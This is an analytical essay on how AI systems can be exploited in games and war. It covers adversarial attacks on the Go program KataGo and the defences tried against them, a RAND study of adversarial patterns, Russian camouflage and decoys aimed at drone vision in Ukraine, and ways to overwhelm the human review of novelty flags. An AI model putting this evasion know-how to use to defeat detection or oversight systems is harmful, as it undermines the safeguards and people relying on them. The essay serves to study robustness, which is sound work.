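In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. All three worked well against existing attacks but failed against adversaries trained afterwards.

| Defence | Games lost to older attacks | Games lost to newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hand-made ring positions to training | None | 65% at 4,096 visits; 91% at 512 visits to a new kind of attack |
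| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% at 65,536 visits; 81% at 512 visits to a separately trained adversary |
| A different type of network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the hand-made defence in December 2022, starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues retrained it until it won again. Wu then added positions from the new attacks, but another version of the adversary, which built a larger, more oblong ring, beat the updated network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

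They also found the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones because it plays as if it could take one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer wrote that the exact form of this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes appear in ordinary games but are harmless there. KataGo's training games had followed the rule, and one of the network's inputs marked the forbidden moves, but its predictions did not reflect the rule in these positions.

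In the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. After nine rounds, the final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using 26% as much computing power as the defended program. A separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore made attacks harder, but it was slow because finding each new attack took far more computing power than training KataGo to beat it. Over the whole process, the attack side used 18 times as much as the defence side.

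The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might have trouble judging a ring that crosses the whole board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. It reached top human level but had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength that reason as it does may stop exploring.

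### What has changed since

The original ring attack mostly no longer works. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more hand-made examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with so many other features of a position that some rare combination will probably still cause a mistake. People, by contrast, tend to grasp the idea from a few examples.

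Network design has improved too. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), alternated convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games per network, all started from positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary succeeded 70% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 24% of the time against the mixed one. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, the test that every defence in 2024 had failed.

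KataGo moved to a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Greater strength should help in ordinary play, but it doesn't settle whether KataGo can still be exploited, since it was already far stronger than any human when Wang and colleagues beat it.

Methods for finding weak points have also improved. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a technique that searches directly for situations where a trained game agent does badly. It works with any type of agent and needs no adversary training, so it should take much less compute than the Go attacks. Both an owner and an enemy could use such a method, and the owner can use it before deploying the system.

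Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied self-play agents in seven environments, mostly small card games, where an attacker could remove some of an agent's available moves. Removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover when training continued under attack. This attacker has more power than the Go adversaries had, so the setting is closer to jamming a link than to outplaying an opponent.

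### Self-play and leagues of opponents

Self-play gives a program wider experience because its opponent improves along with it. The program does not depend on human examples, and it keeps encountering harder positions. The method has produced superhuman chess and Go programs, and related methods have worked in complex video games.

The sensor game shows its basic flaw. Suppose each side always trains a best response to the other's latest strategy. When the army uses the visual sensor, the enemy learns to paint. The army then switches to thermal, the enemy switches to shields, and the army goes back to visual, which restarts the cycle. Over the whole run the army uses each sensor half the time, which would be the ideal mixture, but whichever strategy it holds when training stops is exploitable by 30 points.

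One remedy is to keep each new strategy close to a running average of earlier ones. *GARIP* (2026) tested this method and measured robustness by training a new opponent against each finished program. The method helped in games where plain self-play cycled, including Connect Four and Othello. In a game without such cycles, programs trained by plain self-play were the hardest to exploit.

A league goes further by keeping many opponents. DeepMind used one in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. The main agents played against current and past members of the league, while other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in them. The main agents' training then included whatever the exploiters found. A related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly calculates the best mixture of the strategies found so far, trains a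 best response to it and adds that response to the collection. In the sensor game, PSRO would soon collect both sensors and both disguises and settle on an equal mixture of each pair.

The evidence for leagues is encouraging but mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained exploiters against agents for a two-player fighting game. Agents trained with two-player methods such as leagues and PSRO were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. But human players could still beat the tested agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play looks for the most robust solutions rather than every way of beating an opponent. Exploiters can reveal some of the weaknesses that self-play misses, but only those they happen to find. Wang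 and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both thought that such methods might produce more robust Go programs, but neither group tested this.

### Can simulated opponents cover a real enemy?

Training against simulated opponents prepares a military AI for an enemy tactic only if the simulator contains the tactic, training finds it, and the reply that the system learns works outside the simulation. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) states that extensive self-play in games such as Go and chess should explore the game well enough to reach superhuman level, and KataGo did reach that level. An optimist might argue that an army with enough computing power can simulate so many opponents that any real enemy will resemble one of them. This is a much stronger claim, because it has to cover the tactics of an enemy who is looking for gaps.

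Go meets the requirement that the simulator contain the tactic because its rules define every legal move, but no simulator of war can contain every tactic. Suppose the army in the sensor game upgrades its equipment and points both sensors at every vehicle. If the sensors' misses are independent, they both miss 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of vehicles with either disguise, so the army detects 84%. In a simulator where each vehicle has paint or shields but not both, the enemy cannot lower this figure. A real enemy can put both on the same vehicle. Each sensor then misses 80%, both miss 64%, and detection falls to 36%. More training in the same simulator would not reveal this weakness, because no simulated vehicle has both disguises.

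Go also provides the best evidence that training can miss a tactic even when the simulator contains it. According to the KataGo project's own statistics, its public training run has produced about 95 million games since November 2020. If a dangerous pattern comes up in one game in 10 million, it would have appeared nine or ten times, far too few to affect an average over millions of games. Dedicated exploiters should find more of these patterns because they are rewarded for finding them. But the 2025 paper on software agents argues that a program rewarded for setting another program suitably difficult problems can find ways to earn the reward without teaching the other program anything useful.

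Whether a learned reply works in reality is the hardest requirement to assess from games, because a Go program plays the same game it learned in. A drone that learned to recognize decoys in simulation has to cope with real dust, cheap cameras and decoys made of different materials. Vasankari found shortages of faithful simulators and operational data to be an obstacle, and these shortages make it harder to know in advance whether the reply will work.

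If each requirement held for 90% of new tactics, independently of the others, all three would hold for only 73%, and an intelligent enemy would look for tactics among the remaining 27%. Simulated opponents are still worth having because they remove many of the weaknesses that are easiest to find, and Tseng and colleagues' second defence shows that they can make the remaining ones harder to find.

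The Go attackers also had advantages that an enemy may lack. They could play unlimited games against a frozen copy of the program, whereas an army learns from a limited number of real encounters and often can't tell why a missile missed. An enemy that recovers a working copy of the software gets much closer to the Go attackers' position. Investigators reported finding unencrypted software in a Russian drone, which shows that this can happen. Training data can also help an attacker. Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, told the defence reporter Freedberg: "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system."

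### RAND's case against specially designed attacks

Much academic work on fooling AI concerns "adversarial attacks" in the narrower sense of misleading inputs that an attacker designs using calculations on a neural network. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the Pentagon, concluded that these attacks pose less risk to the military than the academic research suggests. The study considered an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from cameras, radar and communications intelligence.

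The attacks worked well when carried out digitally. In a test on small everyday images, an attacker with full knowledge of a simple model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data still cut it to 18%, so secrecy alone would not have protected the model. Zhang and colleagues caution, however, that the images were unusually uniform and that results will differ between systems.

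They then filmed a Jeep from a drone, with and without printed patterns designed to confuse three detection models. Digital versions of the patterns had reduced detection to nearly zero, but the printed ones worked only below about 100 feet, because above that the camera could no longer resolve them. At the distances from which larger surveillance aircraft operate, a pattern might have to be the size of a football field. Zhang and colleagues add that, at 30 frames per second, even an attack that works on 99% of frames would allow one correct detection every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which is doubtful, since neighbouring frames look nearly the same and will often fool a model together.

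Simpler methods often worked better than specially designed attacks. In a test on recordings of Mandarin speakers, software identified the right speaker 82% of the time. A designed audio attack lowered this to 70%, adding static to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the designed attack was built to fool transcription, a different task. The attack also failed when the researchers played it aloud and sent it by radio, while reducing the sampling rate is easy.

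In a radar simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles reduced a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining brought it back to 56. Reflectors also show up brightly on radar, so they may draw attention to whatever the enemy wants to hide. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, because a printed pattern doesn't fool radar. They warn against combining the sensors' results by a simple vote, and cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software kept reclassifying her and discarding her previous positions.

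The study gives good reasons to doubt that enemies will often use elaborate printed patterns against high-flying sensors. But it left out decoys and attacks through computer networks, and it predates the mass use of AI on small attack drones. Those drones fly low and get very close to their targets, where the patterns on the Jeep did have some effect.

The study also does not show that military AI has low exploitability. If a tarpaulin, a coat of paint or tyres laid on an aircraft's wings defeat a model more cheaply than a calculated pattern does, the enemy's best response is to use one of those instead. The Go adversaries also won without calculated patterns, by playing legal moves. The closest military equivalent is an unusual tactic that uses ordinary equipment.

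Zhang and colleagues also say that updating the model against a specific attack is often trivial once an army has detected it. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but each repaired program then lost to a variation that would have been no harder for a human player to handle.

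## Camouflage and decoys against machine vision in Ukraine

Russian crews have painted trucks with black and white stripes, laid old tyres on bombers and fitted their attack drones with mock missiles. Commentators often describe such measures as ways of defeating AI, but a photograph shows only that a crew used one. We would need evidence of the crew's reasons to know that they were aiming at AI. To know whether the measure worked, we would need a comparison, such as how often software detects striped and plain trucks, and we would need to repeat it over weeks or months to know how long the measure worked. Very little evidence from such comparisons is public.

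| Change | Used? | Aimed at AI? | Worked? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped trucks, from May 2026 | Yes | Very likely | Unknown | Unknown, though experts expected a short time |
| Tyres on bombers, from 2023 | Yes | Probably aimed at missiles that match images, with or without machine learning | Plausible, but without figures from the war | Unknown |
| Mock missiles on Shahed drones | Yes, according to a Ukrainian adviser | No evidence of this | Unknown | Unknown |
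| New drones with unfamiliar sounds | Yes | No evidence of this | Probably, against sound detectors | About a week |

### The drone campaign behind the stripes

In the spring of 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian supply trucks far behind the front. President Zelensky announced that strikes beyond 20 km had quadrupled between February and April, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 investigation. One of the main weapons was the Hornet, a $6,000 polystyrene drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy. It carries a 4.5 kg payload more than 100 km, and a Russian blogger described it flying along roads at an altitude of about 200 metres. One open-source project counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways over three weeks in May, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military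 Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much the Hornet drone's software does without a human. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the drone can recognise a truck and select it without a link to its pilot, but said the exact role of AI is unclear. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, the software may flag an object, but an operator selects it before the drone flies into it. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

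The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a striped KamAZ truck on 30 May, according to UNITED24 Media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described KamAZ and Ural trucks in two patterns, one of fairly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls, which covered even the wheels. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) describes the paint as a counter to the Hornet's optical systems, and Russian military bloggers gave much the same reason. These are not official statements, but paint that makes a truck easier for people to see has few other plausible uses.

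### Why the stripes might work

The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised "dazzle" paint for ships in 1917 to mislead submarine crews about a ship's speed and heading, which they had to estimate before firing a torpedo. The paint on the Russian trucks has to stop software from recognising them as trucks. A drone that corrects its course all the way to the target also has much less need to estimate speed and heading, so dazzle's record at sea is a poor guide to how well the Russian paint works.

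Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that models learn features such as colours, patterns and textures. A model trained mostly on dark green trucks may rely partly on the green. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution". This is covariate shift, like the snow in the earlier example, so training the model on new pictures should be enough to correct it.

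The paint can work just by lowering the model's confidence score for a truck. Suppose a model gives a green truck a score of 0.92 and a striped one 0.55, and reports only scores above 0.7. It won't report the striped truck, even if "truck" is still its best guess. Engineers could lower the threshold to 0.5, but the model would then raise more false alarms on roads that civilians also use. De Cubber made the related point that a model trained to recognise military buses should not extend that category to school buses. A model kept narrow to protect civilians is easier to evade, because a smaller change in a vehicle's appearance can stop the model from recognising it.

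Humphreys expected any one paint job to have a "brief shelf life". Engineers would retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, the Russians would change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. The drone's makers may have less work than this suggests, because they could add many artificial patterns to pictures they already have, so that colour becomes a poor clue and the model relies more on shape. If this worked, one update would cover many later paint jobs. Newdick notes that developers can train such algorithms quickly in a digital environment, but says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless variety of patterns.

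Newdick's article had pictures of both patterns on 1 June, two days after the Defense Express report, so crews were probably trying out different designs from the start. This casts doubt on RFE/RL's suggestion that the swirling pattern might show the cycle already under way.

### Evidence of an effect

Some of the strongest doubts about the paint came from Russians. One blogger thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms but said only combat would show whether it did. The channel Two Majors joked that it would help only a truck driving in a herd of zebras. According to Charter 97, the channel said it had shown the camouflage to three AI services, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which recognised both the truck and the attempt to disguise it.

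The chatbot test shows that stripes don't defeat all machine vision. It is weak evidence about the Hornet, because chatbots run in data centres and were trained on a huge variety of pictures, while a drone must process moving video on a small onboard computer. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies often train small models on small datasets for this reason, and those datasets probably contain fewer odd-looking trucks.

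Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, was just as dismissive. He said on 3 June that his units would hit the vehicles "whatever they paint themselves as", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and a commander has good reason to play down an enemy's countermeasure. Even if he is right about the strikes, his pilots may be finding the vehicles by eye, in which case the strikes would not show whether the paint confuses machine-vision software.

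Strike videos can't show how well the paint works either. A video of a burning striped truck would show that the paint sometimes fails, but not how many striped trucks the software had missed. A useful test would compare the shares of striped and plain trucks that the model flagged in drone footage from the same roads and weeks. Ukraine probably has the footage for such a test and good reason to keep the result secret. Brave1's spokesperson would say only that "we are continuously adapting too".

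In July 2026, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, still described striped trucks as unlikely to appear in training data. This is an expectation about models in general, so it doesn't show whether Ukraine had retrained its own by then.

Russia could have tested the paint against the Hornet's recognition software if it had a working copy, much as the Go researchers trained their adversaries against a copy of KataGo. According to Modern Ghana, Russian volunteers recovered a downed Hornet and wrote a 100-page report on its components. But extracting a usable model is much harder than taking a drone apart, and the bloggers' doubts suggest that they knew of no successful test.

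### Infrared cameras, operators and stripes as a mark

Paint may have little effect on a drone with a thermal camera, which detects heat from the truck's engine and body. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian group Project Ploughshares, made this argument in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), another France 24 article, carried by Modern Ghana. Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI added that much depends on how the drone combines its sensors and whether crews also hide the truck's heat. The stripes can still hide a truck if the software needs both the ordinary and thermal cameras to recognise it, but infrared can make up for the stripes if either camera is enough.

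Human operators are another reason to doubt that the stripes work, because people can easily recognize a striped truck, though only if they look at it. Suppose software flags 90% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, and an operator confirms 95% of the real trucks among the flagged objects. The team then finds about 86% of plain trucks but only 38% of striped ones, because the operator never examines the trucks that the software missed. An operator who watched the whole video would find many more of the striped trucks. Newdick thinks the paint is meant for the stage when a drone searches by itself, and is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a camera. If so, stripes become more useful as each operator supervises more drones, or when jamming cuts the video link.

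The stripes could also make trucks easier to find. Newdick points out that engineers could train a drone to look for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it and any vehicle with it would be Russian. If Russia striped most of its trucks, this would be Ukraine's best response, and Russia would then do better to return to green. Unlike the army in the earlier sensor game, Ukraine wouldn't have to choose between looking for green trucks and striped ones, because engineers can train one model on both.

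Retraining would cause more false alarms. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Suppose 20 striped military trucks and 980 civilian vehicles use a road in a day. A retrained model that catches 90% of the trucks and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles would report 18 trucks and about 10 civilian vehicles. More than a third of its reports would be wrong, even though it flags only 1% of civilian traffic.

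### Tyres on bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 show tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argued that the tyres were more likely meant to confuse weapons that compare camera images with a stored library than to serve as crude armour, as some observers thought. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles, which use infrared cameras in this way, and had reportedly adapted its own Neptune missile to do something similar. Covering much of a wing with rubber tyres could change how it looks in infrared as well as in visible light, which ordinary paint may not do.

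In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example of a change that makes it hard for "a lot of computer vision models" to recognise a plane. The War Zone treated this as confirmation of its theory. Moore's remark is good evidence that American officials took the problem seriously, but it was about vision models in general and gave no result from the war. Central Command's data chief, Michael Foster, had been more careful in an earlier interview, calling defeating AI the "presumed" point of the tyres, according to DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*. Missiles can also match images without machine learning, so a missile fooled by tyres was not necessarily using AI.

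Moore was mainly concerned with the difference in speed. A ground crew can lay tyres on a bomber quickly, while an army might take six months to collect pictures, label them and retrain its model. The crew could put something else on the wings the next day, and the army would have gained very little. This argument holds whether or not the tyres protected any bombers. Moore wanted the soldiers and analysts who notice such a change to be able to label the new images and start the retraining themselves.

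Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, put 12 to 14 strategic bombers out of service, at least temporarily, by the estimate that The Insider considers most credible. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) relays reports that Ukraine trained the drones to hit weak spots using old Russian planes in museums, a source of pictures that Russia could not hide. The number of damaged bombers is not enough to judge whether the tyres worked, which would also require comparing covered and uncovered aircraft and knowing which drones human pilots steered to the end.

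### Decoys that fool people and decoys that fool software

Russia has also tried to make weapons detect targets that aren't there, whereas stripes and tyres are meant to keep them from detecting real ones. It painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a submarine outline with a fake sail appeared at a naval base. Both sides also use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions as decoys.

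In a report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar lists among her key findings that AI-powered recognition counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. She argues that it works without fatigue and picks up subtle distinctions that observers might miss. But in her chapter on target recognition, she also writes that decoys and advanced camouflage confound both algorithms and operators, and that engineers must retrain models often to keep up.

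The two statements are consistent if software does well against deceptions that engineers have already collected and badly against new ones. Ukraine's defence ministry, for example, keeps a separate set of test images that can show the same tank in different colours, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. Passing a test on these images shows that a model can handle those disguises. Bondar relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and gives no test result for the claim about decoys. It is therefore reasonable to believe that some recognition software spots familiar decoys better than tired operators do, but not to infer that it would detect a new one.

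General David Allvin, then US Air Force chief of staff, also doubted that simple decoys would work against advanced algorithms. In August 2024 he said that nobody would mistake an inflatable F-35 for a real one, and that a good decoy would have to imitate the aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", such as its regular movements. An intelligence service can check for those things by watching an airfield for weeks, but a small drone can't when it sees a vehicle for only a few seconds.

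A human check is more useful against decoys than against camouflage stripes, because an operator can reject a false target that the software flags but isn't shown a real one that the software misses. If the software accepts 30% of decoys and the operator accepts half of those, only 15% get through.

### Mock missiles and unfamiliar sounds

Russia has also changed the appearance of the Iranian-designed Shahed drones it uses for long-range attacks on Ukraine. In late 2025 observers saw one carrying a real R-60 air-to-air missile, which can threaten aircraft that hunt the drones. Russia later began fitting fake missiles, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. He said the aim was to intimidate Ukrainian aviation and draw the attention of interceptor units, many of which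 would want to destroy such an "important" target.

Those are effects on people, and Beskrestnov did not mention AI. A mock missile might also confuse an interceptor whose software was trained on pictures of ordinary Shaheds, but his account is no evidence that Russia intended this or that it has happened. He said army aviation knew how to respond and that Ukraine needed to find ways to tell fake missiles from real ones.

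Acoustic detection offers a clearer example of new drones causing trouble for a trained model. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, uses machine learning to tell helicopters, cruise missiles and petrol-engined drones apart. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates all the stations remotely. During that week, a station might still register the new drone as a threat but get its type wrong. A new engine can cause this problem even if its designers never thought about microphones.

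Some changes, such as drones flying higher, cause a detector to fail in ways that retraining can't fix. Zvook can detect drones up to 4.8 km away. It could detect a drone flying at a height of 4 km only within about 2.7 km of a station, measured along the ground, so each station would cover roughly 30% of the area it covers against very low drones. Even a model that recognized the drone's sound perfectly could miss it, because too little of the sound would reach the microphone.

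The week Zvook took may also be a poor guide to how fast Ukraine could respond to striped trucks. A new type of drone that flies across the country passes many microphones, and people on the ground soon learn that it exists. If the software aboard a Hornet fails to detect a striped truck, engineers learn of the new pattern only if the footage survives and somebody notices the missed truck.

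## Noticing the unfamiliar: detection, reasoning and human takeover

A drone that misses a striped truck gives no sign of having missed anything. Three separate abilities would help it do better. Chadwick and colleagues call them detecting a novelty (noticing that something is new), characterising it (working out what it is) and accommodating it (acting well anyway).

In Scenario Zero, a simulated air mission in which the enemy's missiles suddenly fly farther, an agent detects the change if it notices that missiles are hitting jets at distances that should be safe. It characterises the change if it concludes that the range has grown, rather than that a launcher has moved. It accommodates the change if it picks a route that avoids the missiles. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. One that always stayed 80 km from any launcher would survive the new missiles without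 noticing them, while another might notice them at once but be unable to pick a safe route.

### From a novelty score to a refusal

A classifier turns each image x into a list of numbers, φ(x), before it chooses a label. Images that look alike to the model get similar lists. Engineers can average the lists for all training images of class c, which gives a typical point μ_c for tanks, another for trucks, and so on. A simple novelty score is the distance from a new image to the nearest of these points:

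s(x) = min_c ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖

The system abstains when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ, which usually means passing the image to a person. To set τ, engineers compute the score for familiar images held back from training. If 5% of those score above τ, the system will abstain needlessly on about 5% of familiar objects, as long as familiar objects keep looking the way they did. Engineers can't similarly estimate what share of novelties the system will catch, because they have no sample of what the enemy hasn't shown yet.

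Suppose software scans overhead images containing 1,000 familiar objects and 40 new ones each day, and a person needs two minutes to check each object the software abstains on. A stricter system has a lower τ. The catch rates here are invented.

| Setting | Familiar objects stopped | New objects caught | New objects missed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10 (1%) | 16 (40%) | 24 | 52 minutes |
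| Medium | 50 (5%) | 28 (70%) | 12 | 2.6 hours |
| Strict | 200 (20%) | 36 (90%) | 4 | 7.9 hours |

Going from medium to strict catches eight more new objects but causes 150 more needless stops, so it is worthwhile only if missing a new object does more than about 19 times as much harm as a needless stop. The share of objects reaching the checker that really are new also falls, from 62% at the loose setting to 15% at the strict one. A checker who finds nothing in 85 cases out of 100 will probably start to check less carefully.

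An enemy can exploit either misses or needless stops. It can cause a miss with something new that scores as familiar, such as a decoy whose image the system places close to the typical tank. It can cause needless stops by putting out harmless oddities. If it scatters 300 strangely painted dummies and the medium setting stops on 70% of them, the checker gets 210 more cases and seven more hours of work a day. The unit will then be tempted to loosen the threshold, which lets more real novelties through.

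Abstention also works only if the system can pass the case to a human. An analyst's computer can queue an image for review, but a small attack drone with a jammed radio link cannot reach an operator. It can only carry on, turn away or crash, so an enemy who combines jamming with an unusual paint scheme may cause the drone to be wasted.

### How SAIL-ON agents did at Monopoly

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tested whether agents could notice and cope with novelties that their makers had not seen. One test used the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that did best on most measures. An independent evaluator ran trials in which the agent played 100 games against three simple programmed opponents. In one game of each trial, the evaluator introduced a novelty that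 lasted for the rest of the trial.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes how evaluators kept the novelties secret so that agents would not anticipate them. Agents had to send a yes-or-no signal once they were confident they had detected a change. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm earlier in the trial.

| What changed | Novelty detected | Games won | Best rival: detected | Best rival: games won |
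|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 76.5% | – | 63.6% |
| Prices, rents and similar values, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 90% | 68.5% |
| Prices, rents and similar values, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 20% | 46.2% |
| Layout of the board or colour sets, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 20% | 67.7% |
| New kinds of object or action, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 24% | 43.2% |

How often an agent detected a change was a poor guide to how well it played. When the evaluators rearranged the board, the agent reported the change in only a third of trials but won more often than in the normal game. With new kinds of object or action, it reported the change in nearly half the trials but won only 28.9% of games, little better than the 25% that four equal players would each win. A rival won 43.2% of games under the same changes, although no rival detected them in more than 24% of trials.

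The agent's design probably explains much of this. Before each move, it estimates the value of the resulting game state with a formula based on current rents, prices, positions and set sizes. If a property moves, the formula uses its new position whether or not the agent has signalled a novelty. The formula has no term for a new kind of action, so knowing that something has changed doesn't help the agent much.

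Monopoly was also easier than a war in some ways. The agent read the state of the board directly, without sensors, and had time to learn each change because it stayed in place for the rest of the trial. The opponents did not choose the changes to hurt this agent. Some changes may have made the game easier, which is one reason to be careful with the 94.4%.

### General-purpose models when an assumption breaks

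Gopalakrishnan and colleagues wrote their formula by hand for one game, but an agent built on a large language model can in principle reason about anything it can read. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven models reason when a computer task changes while they are working on it.

The models worked in a terminal, typing commands to complete tasks such as processing files. For each task, the researchers took a successful solution and looked for an unstated assumption it relied on, for example that a certain folder accepts new files. They then made the assumption false, in this case by making the folder read-only, without changing the goal or the scoring. They kept only changes that made the old solution fail but that a model could still overcome.

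On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the average for all seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. A model's success on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how well it adapted. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6 fell only from 92.7% to 74.7%.

The agents often noticed evidence of the change, such as a failed command, but did not diagnose its cause. The weaker agents repeated the failed approach, much as the Scenario Zero agent kept sending jets along the same route, and gave up early. When the researchers told the agents what had changed but not how to respond, the agents recovered a substantial part of their lost performance. Training on deliberately altered tasks also helped, including with changes that had not appeared in training.

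These figures could understate how hard novelty is in general, because the researchers used GPT-5.5 to screen the changes and dropped any that it could never overcome. They could also overstate how hard it is for today's models. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions, so that a player must work out the rules by trying things, ARC Prize lists scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-5.5 is older than both, so the gap that Singh and colleagues measured has probably narrowed since.

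That is a large advance in characterising novelty, and it makes it hard to argue that AI can handle only what its training data contained. But both tests give the agent accurate feedback. A terminal prints an error message when a command fails, and a puzzle game follows consistent rules and lets the player try again. A drone crew may get no feedback when a missile misses, or may get false feedback that the enemy has arranged.

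### Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), which predates the current models, draws on economics to argue that relying more on AI would make people more important in war.

The paper divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, according to Georgia Tech's account of it. Prediction means using data to fill in something unknown, such as what a blurred object is. Judgment means deciding how best to act given one's goals and values.

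Predicting what a target is differs from deciding how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a vehicle is a rocket launcher and a 40% chance that it is a bus full of civilians. A commander values destroying the launcher at 10 points and counts hitting the bus as a loss of L points. Striking is then worthwhile if 0.6 × 10 is more than 0.4 × L, which means L is below 15. If a better model raises the probability of a launcher to 95%, the limit rises to 190, but someone still has to decide what L is.

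Goldfarb and Lindsay's next premise is that machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When one thing becomes cheaper, the things people use with it tend to become more valuable, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. For prediction, those things are good data and clear judgment. They then say that both may be missing in war, or scarcer than in business. Enemies hide and deceive, large wars are rare, and governments, allies and officers disagree about what they want and what they will risk for it.

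Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that the human element becomes more important when armed forces adopt AI. These forces will also tend to become more complex, because they need people to manage data and judgment for many different tasks, and both data and judgment will be attractive targets for an opponent. They had already described human judgment as both a strength and a liability in the subtitle of their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

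The Vietnam War offers good support for the premise about data. The Pentagon measured progress partly by counting enemy dead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) recounts that units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. A later survey found that only 2% of American commanders thought the measure effective. The data were wrong without any enemy tampering, and a model trained on them would have learned to predict the exaggerated reports rather than the actual number of dead.

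The premises support the claim that judgment becomes more valuable. The claim that *human* judgment becomes more valuable also assumes that machines can't supply that judgment. Current general-purpose models cast doubt on this assumption, though more in some cases than in others.

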